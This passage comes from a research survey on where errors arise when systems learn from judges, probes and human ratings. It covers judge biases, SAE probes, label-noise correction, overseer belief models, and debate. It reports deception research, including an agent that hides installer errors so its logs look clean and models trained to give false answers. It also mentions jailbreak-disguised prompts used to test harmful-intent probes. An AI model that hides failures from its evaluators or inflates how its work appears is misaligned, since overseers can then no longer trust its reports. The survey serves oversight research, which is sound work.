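They tested this on 60 sets of answers, drawing the trusted labels 100 times for each. With five labels, the test wrongly switched the correction on in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more it never did, although 60 sets are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The test often missed cases where the correction would help, switching it on in 22% of them with five labels and 59% with forty. Recall in those cases reached 0.76 with forty labels, compared with 0.85 with the correction always on and about 0.61 with it always off. Forty labels from a strong judge cost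 about ten times as much as the cheap judge's entire evaluation of one set, but one decision can cover many sets of the same kind.

In the other remedy, an evaluator writes a terse and an elaborate version of each answer, with the same content, and has the judge compare them. The model assigns both versions the same quality, so the quality terms cancel, leaving only c and κ. Suppose a judge chooses the elaborate version 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. These rates correspond to log-odds of 2.20 and 0.85. Their average, 1.52, is the taste for elaboration, and half their difference, 0.67, is the preference for the first position.

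This change in design made it possible to estimate c, which no number of ordinary comparisons could do. As c moved up to one unit either side of its estimate, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 with 8 paired contents and by 172.7 with 40. When Xu and colleagues analysed the same verdicts as though every version had its own quality, the log-likelihood did not vary with c.

Estimating c from paired versions assumes that both versions are equally good. That was safe in the experiment, where the added phrases added no information. In other settings, a longer answer may explain something the shorter one leaves out, and c then mixes an unjustified taste with a preference that people share. Asking people to compare some of the same pairs would show how much of the taste is specific to the judge. The experiments also measured how precisely c could be estimated, but not how many more of the best answers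 the judge found after the correction.

### Adding more judges

Another common remedy is to poll several judges and take the majority verdict. If each of five judges is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that the errors are far from independent.

They asked the same judge repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, and measured the correlation ρ between its errors. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for judges from the MiniMax family. They then predicted the accuracy of a majority vote with a model in which the chance of a correct verdict varies from question to question, so that easy questions get nearly unanimous correct votes and hard ones nearly unanimous wrong votes. Under that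 model, with ρ at 0.7, taking the majority of five votes raises a judge's accuracy from 80% to only 81%.

The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Correlation between its votes did not limit this gain, because a judge that is right less than half the time would get worse with independent votes, falling to about 43% with five. The repeated-vote juries taken together are stronger evidence that correlation affects accuracy. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on PandaLM, another benchmark, while predictions that allowed for correlation were off by less than 1.

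Repeated votes average out a judge's randomness, but not a bias that all the votes share. Stronger judges still have such biases. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges in the study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Juries that combined different model families also performed worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent. This may be partly because all the members received the same prompt.

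## Probes trained on richer features or corrected labels

A judge has to read an answer and write a verdict. A probe is much cheaper, because it uses numbers that the network has already computed. To train a linear probe, researchers collect texts that people have labelled, for example as harmful (1) or harmless (0). They run the network on each text and record its activations h at one layer, usually at the last token. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

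P(label = 1) = logistic(w·h + b)

makes the labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The network itself does not change.

A probe's errors can come from four places. The labels may be wrong. The activations may not contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. With few examples, the fit may rely on chance patterns in the training set. And the texts the probe is used on may differ from the ones it was trained on.

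Sparse autoencoders are meant to improve the features a probe is trained on, and label correction is meant to account for people's labeling mistakes. Only label correction uses a better model of people. A sparse autoencoder gives a richer model of the network, which involves the same kind of trade-off but no human-model error.

### What a sparse autoencoder adds and loses

A single number in a network's activations rarely corresponds to one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the same activations as a combination of a few features, called latents, out of many thousands. An encoder turns h into a list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction of one latent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training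 objective as the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Ω(z)

where Ω penalises active latents and λ sets how heavily. The remainder, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. A probe that uses only z loses whatever information the remainder contains.

An SAE probe typically uses the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. With k = 16, it fits 16 weights instead of several thousand, so it should have less estimation error when labels are scarce. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they hoped that in difficult conditions this advantage would outweigh the lost information.

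### Tests on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, using 113 yes-or-no tasks. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and measured its AUC on test data. They then repeated this with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes added to the candidates.

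With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. (For flipped labels the comparison was between logistic regression and one SAE probe, because the validation labels were corrupted too.)

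SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. When every probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across all tokens raised this to 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, through a learned weighting, the figure fell to 8.7%.

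This may partly explain a more favourable result from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that SAE probes using all tokens generally beat last-token probes on GPT-4o's activations, although not for sentiment when labels were scarce. They did not test ordinary probes with a learned weighting over tokens. The SAE probes generalised worse in two of four tests on a different kind of text. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing all such disagreements to the baselines, since the studies also differ in models, data and classifiers.

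When labels are scarce, a simpler remedy is to add negative or synthetic examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. Doubling the positives with synthetic examples helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples made most probes worse, though SAE probes kept improving.

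### How much the reconstruction loses

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task closer to practical monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

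An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes using a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new ones.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of h. This probe was not restricted to a few latents, so any drop in performance came from information lost in the reconstruction. AUC fell by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed nearly all of the drop. Training the SAE further on chat data only reduced the drop on new prompts to 0.039.

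The comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. One latent that separated the classes well seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training, so the ordinary probe benefited too. Smith and colleagues still decided to lower the priority of fundamental SAE research, citing the result of the comparison and failures on other tasks.

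Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because the task may not depend on only a few concepts. This is a good objection to judging SAEs by this result, and it means nobody knows how well a perfect description of the network would detect harmful intent. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that harmful intent is a concept people need to detect, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever the cause.

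Artificial data avoids part of this problem because researchers know the true features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the task was to detect those features themselves, so a perfect SAE would do well. Ordinary probes reached an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Most of that shortfall must come from imperfect SAEs, since the concepts were simple by construction.

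Better reconstruction may not make SAE probes as accurate as ordinary ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data while explaining about 71% of the variance. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) improved reconstruction on a small language model, but probe accuracy rose only from 93.69% to 93.71%. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that ordinary probes also fail on new combinations of concepts. None of these results reverses the earlier finding that SAE probes rarely beat good ordinary ones.

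### Correcting for flipped labels

Label correction starts from a simple human model. A labeller marks a true statement false with probability ρ₁ and a false statement true with probability ρ₀, whatever the statement is about. If p is the probability that a statement is true given the activations, the labeller calls it true with probability

s = (1 − ρ₁)·p + ρ₀·(1 − p)

The arithmetic is the same as for a judge's error rates, but here it is applied while training the probe. An uncorrected probe learns s, the probability that the recorded label is positive, rather than p, the probability that the true label is positive. Forward correction, the most common method, treats the probe's output as an estimate of p, converts it to an estimate of s using the flip rates, and fits that estimate to the recorded labels. With exact rates, unlimited data and a probe that can represent p, the probe learns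 p.

Correcting the labels may bring little gain. As with a judge that has the same error rates for every model, the flips do not change the ranking as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. A probe that has learned s perfectly therefore has the same AUC as one that has learned p. Correction then improves only the probabilities and the choice of cut-off. If the two rates are equal, a cut-off of 50% is already right without correction.

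Suppose a labeller flips the labels of 20% of true statements and 20% of false ones. To estimate these rates, a team checks ten statements of each kind and finds four flips among the true ones and one among the false ones. With a 20% flip rate, four or more flips in ten happen about 12% of the time. The team therefore uses ρ₁ = 0.4 for true statements and ρ₀ = 0.1 for false ones. The table shows what a flexible probe would learn from unlimited labels for three equally common kinds of statement.

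| True probability | No correction | Correct rates | Badly estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 10% | 32% |
| 40% | 44% | 40% | 68% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 100% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the uncorrected probe is right 80% of the time, which is the best possible. The badly corrected probe classifies the middle group as true and is right only 73% of the time. By this measure, the human-model error was zero and the correction added about seven points of inference error. The badly corrected probe's probabilities are also further from the truth on average than the uncorrected probe's.

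Correction is more useful when a labeller's mistakes are mostly of one kind. If a labeller misses 40% of true statements but never accepts a false one, an uncorrected probe gives a statement that is 80% likely to be true a score of 48% and rejects it. Correcting with even a poor estimate of the miss rate, such as 30%, would raise the score to 69%.

Label-noise rates are often hardest to estimate when the labels are worst. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) compared several estimators, and all of them had larger errors when 45% of labels were flipped to another class than when 20% were spread evenly over the classes.

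Knowing the exact label-error rates does not guarantee success either. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) trained deep image classifiers using forward correction with the true rates. Accuracy rose early, then fell back to the level reached without correction as the networks memorised the wrong labels. When they trained only a linear classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained network, correction clearly improved accuracy, especially with heavy noise, and made its predicted probabilities more reliable.

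That second set-up resembles a probe, but its data were images. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested flip-rate correction on probes of language models. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies such a correction to the rewards used to train language models. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped probe labels but did not correct for the flips. So nobody knows whether the correction would help probes of language models, or how accurate the estimated rates would have to be.

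### What is true and what a labeller would say

People tend to accept falsehoods that sound plausible, so their errors are not random, and knowing the average flip rate is not enough to correct them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen when it is not. A classifier trained on people's judgments could learn to report either what is happening or what a person watching the screen would conclude. Both fit the training data equally well if the people judged every example correctly.

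If the people who labelled the training data were sometimes wrong, training favours a probe that predicts their judgments over one that predicts the truth. Suppose 500 statements are true and 500 are false, and a labeller gets everything right except for 100 popular misconceptions, which are marked as true. A probe that predicts the labeller's judgments matches all 1,000 labels, while a probe that predicts the truth matches 900.

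Even with the exact average error rates, ρ₁ = 0 and ρ₀ = 0.2, the probe that predicts the labeller's opinion still has a lower loss than the truth probe after forward correction. This happens because the human model represents the labeller's mistakes as random, when they depend on the statement. If both probes output only 0 or 1, each has a loss of −ln 0.8 on each of the 400 false statements that the labeller rejected, for a total of 89. The truth probe also has a loss of −ln 0.2 on each of the 100 misconceptions, which raises its total to 250, while the opinion probe's total stays at 89.

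Kantamneni and colleagues found possible signs of this in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a logistic regression probe trained on the original labels agreed with the vote much less often than a single SAE latent did, though their overall accuracy was about the same. The probe may have learned the labellers' mistakes. But any classifier that follows the labels less closely will do better where the labels are wrong, and since the overall accuracy of the two was about the same, the latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

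Models built to give wrong answers make it easier to test whether a probe can follow the truth when a model's answers do not. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one arithmetic task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob.

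The best method recovered 75% of the gap in AUC between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on the truth. A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's own prompts recovered 98%. The truth could therefore be read almost fully from the activations, and most of the shortfall probably came from the change in prompts and difficulty. These probes were trained on correct labels, so the experiment does not show what happens when the labeller makes the same mistakes as Bob.

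The layer a probe reads also matters. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers were less predictable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models trained by reward to give a prescribed answer, which was sometimes false. It deliberately fitted probes only on cases where the prescribed answer was true, so the training data could not separate the true answer from the prescribed one. When the model deceived, probes at middle layers still followed the truth, but those at later layers reversed. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive cases where labelled examples exist.

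Networks may represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to recognise true statements and another to separate what people in a historical era believed from what they would have thought false. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so a statement's score on one does little to predict its score on the other. The paper cautions that its truth probe may partly measure how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

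Even accurate labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what the network represents. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point and adds that some statements are neither true nor false. A probe trained on only two labels often classed such statements as true or false with high confidence.

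## Modelling what an overseer can see and believes

Labels can also be wrong because the labeller couldn't see the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The agent can run an installer with error messages switched off. If the installation then fails, the log contains no trace of the attempt, and the person may think the agent never tried to install that package. This log looks better to the person than one full of errors, so training on the person's ratings teaches the agent to switch the messages off.

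### Rating what seems to have happened

Suppose the installation works half the time. A person who finds nothing in the log about the package thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. With some invented values:

| What happened | True value | What the log contains | Value learned from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 6 | Success message | 6 |
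| Skipped | 0 | Nothing | −0.6 |
| Failed, errors shown | −5 | Errors | −5 |
| Failed, errors hidden | −6 | Nothing | −0.6 |

The person rates both silent logs at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. A learner that treats the ratings as reports on what really happened concludes that a hidden failure is worth −0.6, when its true value is −6, the worst of the four outcomes. Installing with the errors hidden is truly worth 0 on average, and installing openly is worth 0.5. Under the learned values, installing openly is still worth 0.5 but hiding the errors is worth 2.7, so the trained agent hides them. Mild suspicion would not prevent this, because the agent would stop hiding errors only if the person thought a hidden failure more than 83% likely.

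Lang and colleagues prove a general version. Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, let o(s) be what the evaluator sees of it, and let B(s′ | o) be the probability that the evaluator gives to s′ after seeing o. Assume that the evaluator follows the Bradley–Terry model, but compares expected values under these beliefs. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary reward learning then recovers, up to a constant,

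G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over every possible s′. This is the value that s appears to have. The result requires that the same events always produce the same observation, and it applies to DPO as well.

A policy trained on apparent value can go wrong in two ways. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its value more, and its apparent value rises. In overjustification, the policy makes the evaluator underestimate its value less, but lowers its true value. Neither definition requires intent. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

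Apparent value equals true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If the apparently best policy has higher apparent value but lower true value than the truly best policy, it must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

### Adding the evaluator's beliefs to the human model

A learner that knows B can attribute each rating to the events the evaluator believed had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of two installation tasks. Ordinary reward learning missed the best policy in all four, and the learner with the belief model found it in three. In one task, ordinary learning skipped the installation when the evaluator trusted silent logs and produced a long log that nobody wanted when the evaluator distrusted them. The learner with the belief model chose a plain installation in both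 cases.

It failed in one version because a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no rating could show what the evaluator thought of suppressing them. One of the three successful versions had the same problem, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck.

These learners received the evaluator's exact beliefs and choice probabilities and then planned exactly, so the test measures how much human-model error a belief model can remove when there is almost no inference error. According to a theorem, if the ratings would fully determine the values given the correct beliefs, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values, though the multiplier can be large when the ratings barely determine them. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where the ratings don't fully determine the values,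 and some rewards that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ordinary reward learning does.

Nobody could write down a probability for every possible course of events, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. Their belief model has four parts:

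- a list of the features that the evaluator cares about;
- for each possible behaviour ξ, a vector λ(ξ) of how strongly each feature is really present;
- for each observation o, a vector ε(o) of how strongly the evaluator believes each feature to be present;
- a set V of the reward vectors that are possible in the first place.

A reward vector R gives the value of each feature. The true value of a behaviour is λ(ξ)·R, and the evaluator's rating is ε(o)·R. The learner looks for an R in V that reproduces the ratings, then applies it to the real features. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré cite, people gave good ratings to a simulated robot hand that appeared to grasp a ball but was only hovering in front of it. With a belief model, the learner would count those ratings in favour of grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

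### A reviewer who misses a flaw

One of their examples is a code reviewer who overlooks a vulnerability. Here is a smaller version, with invented ratings:

| Program | Really present | Reviewer believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 4 |
| B | Works, has a flaw | Works | 4 |
| C | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −3 |

Let v be the value of working code and u the value of a flaw. A learner with the right belief model infers v = 4 from programs A and B, and v + u = −3 from C, so u = −7. Program B is therefore worth −3, though it was rated 4. A learner that assumes the reviewer notices everything has to fit v + u to both 4 and −3. Its least-squares estimate is u = −3.5, half the true penalty.

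Without program C, the belief model would not constrain u at all. None of the remaining ratings depends on u, so a large positive value would fit them as well as −7 does. Lang and Forré call this the ambiguity. It consists of every change in the values of behaviours that can come from adding a reward vector R′ in V without changing any rating, which means that ε(o)·R′ = 0 for every observation o.

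A belief model is complete if it has no ambiguity. This holds if the real features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of feature vectors that the evaluator believed in at some point. If V contains every possible reward vector, this condition is also necessary. In the example, B's real features match those the reviewer saw in C. The model can therefore be complete even if the reviewer misjudges many programs, provided they sometimes notice each kind of flaw.

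Prior knowledge about the reward can also remove the ambiguity. Lang and Forré imagine a robot hand that presses a button in a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees only from below. The ratings cannot show whether pressing the button is worth more in the upper row than in the lower one. A learner that correctly assumes the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation can still infer the right values.

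The belief model must be roughly right about what the reviewer noticed. If it wrongly assumes that the reviewer caught B's flaw and missed C's, the best fit is u = +3.5. Training would then favour insecure code, whereas the learner with no belief model at least got the sign right.

A cruder belief model can be safer. Suppose it includes only the share of flaws that the reviewer notices, and uses that share as the believed strength of the flaw in both B and C. With the correct share of one half, the fit is again u = −7. With an estimated share r, the fit is −3.5/r. This is closer to the truth than −3.5 for any r between a third and one. A team that thinks its reviewer catches only a quarter of the flaws would get −14, and would do better to assume that the reviewer catches them all.

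### Covering a belief model nobody can write down

Nobody has a full list of the features an evaluator cares about, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model covers another if, for every reward the second allows, the first allows a reward that produces the same ratings and the same true values. If a model is complete and covers the true one, any reward it allows that reproduces the ratings also gives the right values. A model covers the true one whenever the same linear map turns its features into the evaluator's, both for what is really present and for what the evaluator believes is present.

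For example, an engineer might list injection flaws and memory flaws separately when the reviewer thinks only of "flaws". Adding the two features gives the reviewer's feature, so the engineer's model covers the reviewer's. But if program C has an injection flaw, its rating no longer determines the penalty for memory flaws, and the engineer needs another example. A covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Using one means the engineer needs to know less about how the reviewer thinks, but has to collect more varied ratings.

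Lang and Forré suggest using a large model's internal activations as the features. A team would show the model only what the evaluator saw and fit a linear probe to predict the evaluator's ratings from the model's activations. The team would then show the model the complete behaviour and apply the same probe to the resulting activations.

The difficult part is giving the model the evaluator's blind spots in the first step. If the evaluator only lacks information, the team can train the reward model as usual but hide from it whatever the evaluator could not see. If the evaluator also misunderstands what they can see, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal.

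They ran no experiments. Their theory assumes that the translation between features is exact, and they leave an approximate version to future work. The probes for harmful intent lost accuracy on new kinds of prompt, so a probe fitted to partial views may not work on complete ones.

### When more comparisons stop helping

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse the inference error in a related problem. The beliefs in their work are the learner's own, about a hidden state that it never observes directly. The hidden state might include what a user intends or has misunderstood. The learner proceeds in three steps:

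1. From recorded interactions, it estimates how the hidden state changes and what signs each state gives.
2. It uses these estimates to update a probability for every hidden state after each new sign.
3. It averages the reward features over these probabilities and fits a Bradley–Terry reward to people's comparisons.

Any error in the first step affects every update in the second. But Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected belief error stays below 1/(1 − α) times the error that one update can add, where a smaller α means that old errors fade faster. The multiplier is 2 when α is 0.5 and 10 when α is 0.9. The proof requires α to be below 1, which may not hold when the hidden state changes almost deterministically.

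Their main result limits the error in the reward weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

√(d/N) + ε/√ζ + √ζ

for N comparisons, d reward features, an average belief error of ε and a regularisation constant ζ.

The first term is the statistical error, which shrinks as people make more comparisons. The second comes from fitting the reward to features computed from wrong beliefs. More comparisons do not reduce it, because the features are wrong in all of them. If anything, the guaranteed ε rises slightly with N, since it has to hold for every recorded run. The third term comes from keeping the calculation stable when the comparisons contain little information about some of the weights. The proof needs a ζ that grows with ε, so reducing the belief error also reduces this term. Halving the last two terms requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter of its current value.

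The table puts numbers into the full formula, using the settings from Zolnouri and Cayci's simulation, with five features, runs of ten steps and a belief error of 0.05. The statistical term is calculated for 95% confidence.

| Comparisons | Statistical term | Belief-error term | Regularisation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.5 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 34.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 16.3 |
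| 10,000 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 8.2 |

Beyond about 1,100 comparisons, more than half of the total comes from the two terms that labels cannot reduce. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to a million lowers the total by less than 7%.

These totals are very loose upper bounds. In this simulation, the true and estimated weights both have a length of at most 1, which alone keeps the error below about 4.4, and every total in the table is higher than that. The formula shows which parts of the bound respond to more labels, but a team could not use it to predict how large its error will be or when its own labels will stop helping.

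In the simulation, Zolnouri and Cayci added belief errors of a chosen size directly to the features, then fitted rewards to between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The measured error fell as comparisons increased and stayed well below the bound. It was also generally larger when the beliefs were worse, but their error measure exaggerates this because it includes ζ, which rises from 0.88 to 6.55 as the belief error goes from 0.05 to 0.30. The same mistake in the weights can therefore count for up to 2.7 times as much. On an ordinary distance scale, the curves for different belief errors cross in places.

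Two more simulations covered the earlier steps. Belief error levelled off over 25 steps instead of building up, as the theory predicts. Estimating how the hidden state behaves was harder. After 20 rounds of fitting, the median error was still 42% of its starting value, even with 80,000 recorded interactions and test cases that Zolnouri and Cayci had selected to suit the theory.

None of the simulations includes a learner that ignores hidden states and fits a reward directly to what it observes. Zolnouri and Cayci argue only that exact beliefs can distinguish situations that look the same to such a learner. It is unknown whether inferred beliefs are accurate enough to meet the break-even condition.

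### Helping the evaluator instead

A team can also keep the simple human model and show the evaluator more, so that ratings more accurately describe what happened. This would help a belief model too, since completeness depends on evaluators noticing each kind of flaw at least sometimes. However, the additional information shown to evaluators can itself be wrong.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it judged only 60.5% correctly, while a majority vote of people got 71.3% right. Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups different forms of AI help and compared their accuracy on these 280 sentences with an unaided group's.

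Showing people the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A loss of about 22 points on the sentences where the verdict was wrong would cancel the 15-point gain on the 60% where it was right.

Only one form of help significantly raised overall accuracy: search results and quoted evidence, without any reasoning or verdict. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others (61.5% unaided, 64.0% with help). Using the fact-checker's verdicts where it was confident and a vote of people with this help elsewhere gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% when the people were unaided. Practice may explain some of the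 two-point difference, because the people with help did the task later and could have taken part before.

Practice mattered in the last round. People's unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest form of help made them less accurate. The assistant had fewer of their mistakes to correct, but it could still mislead them.

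In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A one-round debate in the same study had no significant effect, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that three rounds helped. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was true, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Guessing would score 50%, so about half of the improvement from debate could have come from just making people unsure of their wrong beliefs.

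Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and it would probably have been more accurate if it had kept its first answers.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests a way to predict such failures. In its experiments on code and logic problems with checkable answers, one model proposed an answer, another criticised it and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic improved on a single adviser only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In two pairings of models, the critic was no better than the judge and debate did not help. The judges in those pairings also checked the work much less often once a critic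 had spoken. Dropping the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit with fewer rounds.

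## How to find which error to reduce first

The larger error differed from case to case, and sometimes within a case. The table compares the main cases. Wainwright's experiment and the experiment on sparse features involved no model of people, but they had the same trade-off.

| Case and refinement | Machinery it needs | Larger error | How researchers measured it | What could reverse the result |
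|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues: each person's planning bias | A trainable network in place of an exact planner | Inference error for noise-free people, human-model error for noisy, short-sighted ones | Ran an exact planner on the same simulated people | A score that depends on the route; for noisy people, an exact planner that allows for noise |
| Wainwright: true parameters in place of fitted ones | An approximate predictor | Inference error, on very noisy data | Compared both with the best possible predictor | Cleaner data |
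| Knox and colleagues: regret in place of partial return | Estimates of the best achievable value | Human-model error, on the first batch of answers | Taught people a game with a known reward | Comparisons that include early endings; tasks too large to plan exactly |
| Razin and colleagues: a reward model that ranks answers perfectly | Policy gradient | Inference error, early in training | Trained on the true reward as well as learned ones | Longer training; using scores only to pick the best answer |
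| Lee and colleagues: a judge's error rates | Rates estimated from human labels | Inference error below about 74 labels in the worked example, human-model error above | Used formulas in the same units | A more or less accurate judge |
| Xu and colleagues: a judge's taste for elaborate answers | A prior that separates taste from quality | Human-model error for five biased judges, inference error for an unbiased one | Built sets of answers with known quality | Elaborate answers that really are better |
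| Smith and colleagues: sparse features for a probe | A sparse autoencoder | Inference error, on new kinds of prompt | Trained a probe on the reconstruction | A more faithful autoencoder |
| Lang and colleagues: what the evaluator believes | A belief model, supplied exactly | Human-model error | Simulated evaluators with known beliefs | Beliefs that the learner has to infer |

### Conditions that recur

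Refinements tended to do worse than the simple model when the simple model was already nearly right, as with the noise-free people in the gridworlds and GPT-4.1's ranking of chatbots. They also tended to do worse when the data contained little evidence about the quantity they added, as with a judge's taste for elaborate answers, or when there were few labels to estimate it from.

A small error can also grow at a later stage. Correcting for a judge's error rates magnifies chance errors when the judge is weak, and sampling noise can exceed the signal from a reward model whose scores barely differ.

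Refinements did better when the simple model was badly wrong, for example because it treated noise as intention or a hidden failure as a harmless omission. In those experiments, the researchers also supplied the quantity that the refinement added or had thousands of examples to learn it from.

### Step 1: choose the final loss

The loss should measure what people get from the finished system, and every later test should use the same loss. A more convenient measure can miss a real gain. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* tested a system that writes captions for photographs. Correcting the list of objects and activities that the system detected raised the share of captions that human raters found satisfactory from 57.8% to 68.0%. BLEU-4, an automatic score based on four-word phrases shared with human captions, rose only from 0.294 to 0.295.

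Automatic checks of success can have the same weakness. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The benchmark counts a task as done if the final database matches the expected one, but passing this check was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversations.

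Human ratings can mislead too. If the people who score the finished system have the same blind spots as the people who trained it, both groups will approve of the same hidden failures, and the measured loss will leave out that human-model error. At least some scorers should be able to see what really happened.

### Step 2: check that the data can determine the new parameter

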